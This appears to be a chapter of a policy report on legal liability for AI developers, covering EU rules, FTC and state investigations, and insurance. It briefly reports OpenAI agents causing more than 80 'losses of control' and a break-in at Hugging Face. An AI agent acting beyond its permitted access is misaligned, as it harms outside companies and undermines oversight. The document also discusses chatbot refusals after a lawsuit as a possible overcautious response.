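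The disclosure rule is probably the most useful for accountability because it discourages secrecy. A developer that keeps poor records or hides its tests loses its best means of defending itself.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover financial loss on its own or discrimination, so the shopkeeper can't use the directive to challenge the loan refusal. A separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have made fault and causation easier to prove in a wider range of claims, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The shopkeeper has to rely on national law, or on the GDPR's right to compensation if the bank mishandled personal data.

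### Investigations by the FTC, the states and Congress

An investigation often comes before a penalty and can have consequences even if no case follows. On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. In 2025, the FTC had already used its power to compel information from companies about how their companion chatbots protect minors.

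The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, such as a false claim about safety testing, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. The orders can be severe. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance after the FTC alleged that its system had falsely flagged customers as shoplifters.

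Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026. Lying to a Senate committee is a crime, but the committee cannot fine a company or compensate a victim. Hawley's inquiry could also slow in January, when the new Democratic majority will decide which subpoenas to issue.

Investigators depend on companies to answer their questions fully. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), although IBTimes UK says October. His complaint describes the response as "a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. A court can settle this dispute by comparing what the subpoena asked for with what OpenAI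 handed over.

Although contested, this investigation produced a count of more than 80 losses of control, which SB 53's reporting rules had not made public. A loss of control need not involve an outside victim, so the count doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents attacked 80 companies.

### Does liability make companies careful or secretive?

The first argument for liability is that developers understand their own models better than any regulator does, so if they have to pay for harm, they can look for the cheapest way to prevent it without waiting for a rule. Liability also gives victims some compensation, which fines paid to the state do not. Lawsuits can also reveal internal documents that a company would not publish voluntarily.

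Kierans and colleagues argue that liability also encourages openness, because thorough records help a careful company prove it took care. They cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, who said that documenting good governance can reduce an operator's exposure to liability and make the operator easier to insure.

The opposing argument is that a written warning can become the claimant's best evidence. If an engineer writes that a safeguard fails one time in ten and the company releases the product anyway, the memo shows that managers knew of the risk. Lawyers may advise staff to write less, or route safety reviews through the legal department to keep them confidential. Kierans and colleagues are right about companies that act on their warnings, but a company that ignores them benefits from having no record. Rules like the EU's presumption of defect reduce that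 benefit if courts treat missing records with suspicion.

Hospitals faced a similar choice about admitting medical errors. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. A 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues found that monthly lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes may explain part of the fall, but openness clearly didn't cause the surge in lawsuits that many hospitals feared.

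Liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it, although vaccination prevented far more harm than it caused. Chatbot developers may respond less drastically, by restricting what their products will discuss. According to Thubron, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 after the Raine lawsuit. That may prevent dangerous conversations, but a blunt refusal could also leave some teenagers with nobody to tell.

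### Safe harbours and insurance

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. SB 53's good-faith exception for statements about risk, which Illinois also has, is a small example. The RISE Act of 2025, a broader proposal in Congress, would protect AI developers from many lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their products with clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and detailed specifications and keep both up to date. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly.

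This trade would give developers a strong reason to disclose, but a patient harmed by a faulty tool might then be able to recover money only from the doctor. A safe harbour that grants immunity for completing a checklist also gives developers no financial reason to do anything the checklist omits, and a checklist for AI will soon be out of date. California's SB 813 avoids most of this problem by treating a recognised audit as evidence in court but not as a complete defence.

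Compulsory insurance would address the problem that a company can't pay out more than it has. A developer worth $50 billion could cover at most a tenth of $500 billion in harm, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the developer's conduct also risked an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would then pay something for that risk while it still could. Courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and those estimates would be easy to dispute.

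The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped American nuclear operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which makes quick compensation more likely. Kierans and colleagues point out that victims or taxpayers would have to bear any damage above the cap, but they still suggest using a similar cap to attract AI developers into a certification scheme with strict documentation rules. After the vaccine lawsuits, Congress instead created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A similar fund for AI would need a list of injuries that AI systems are known to cause, and the chatbot cases show that such a list would be contested.

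Insurers could act as private inspectors by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. But in late 2025 several large American insurers instead asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but AI has a short history and no reliable incident rate. They could price the risk better if developers shared their records of near misses and of how much people use their systems.
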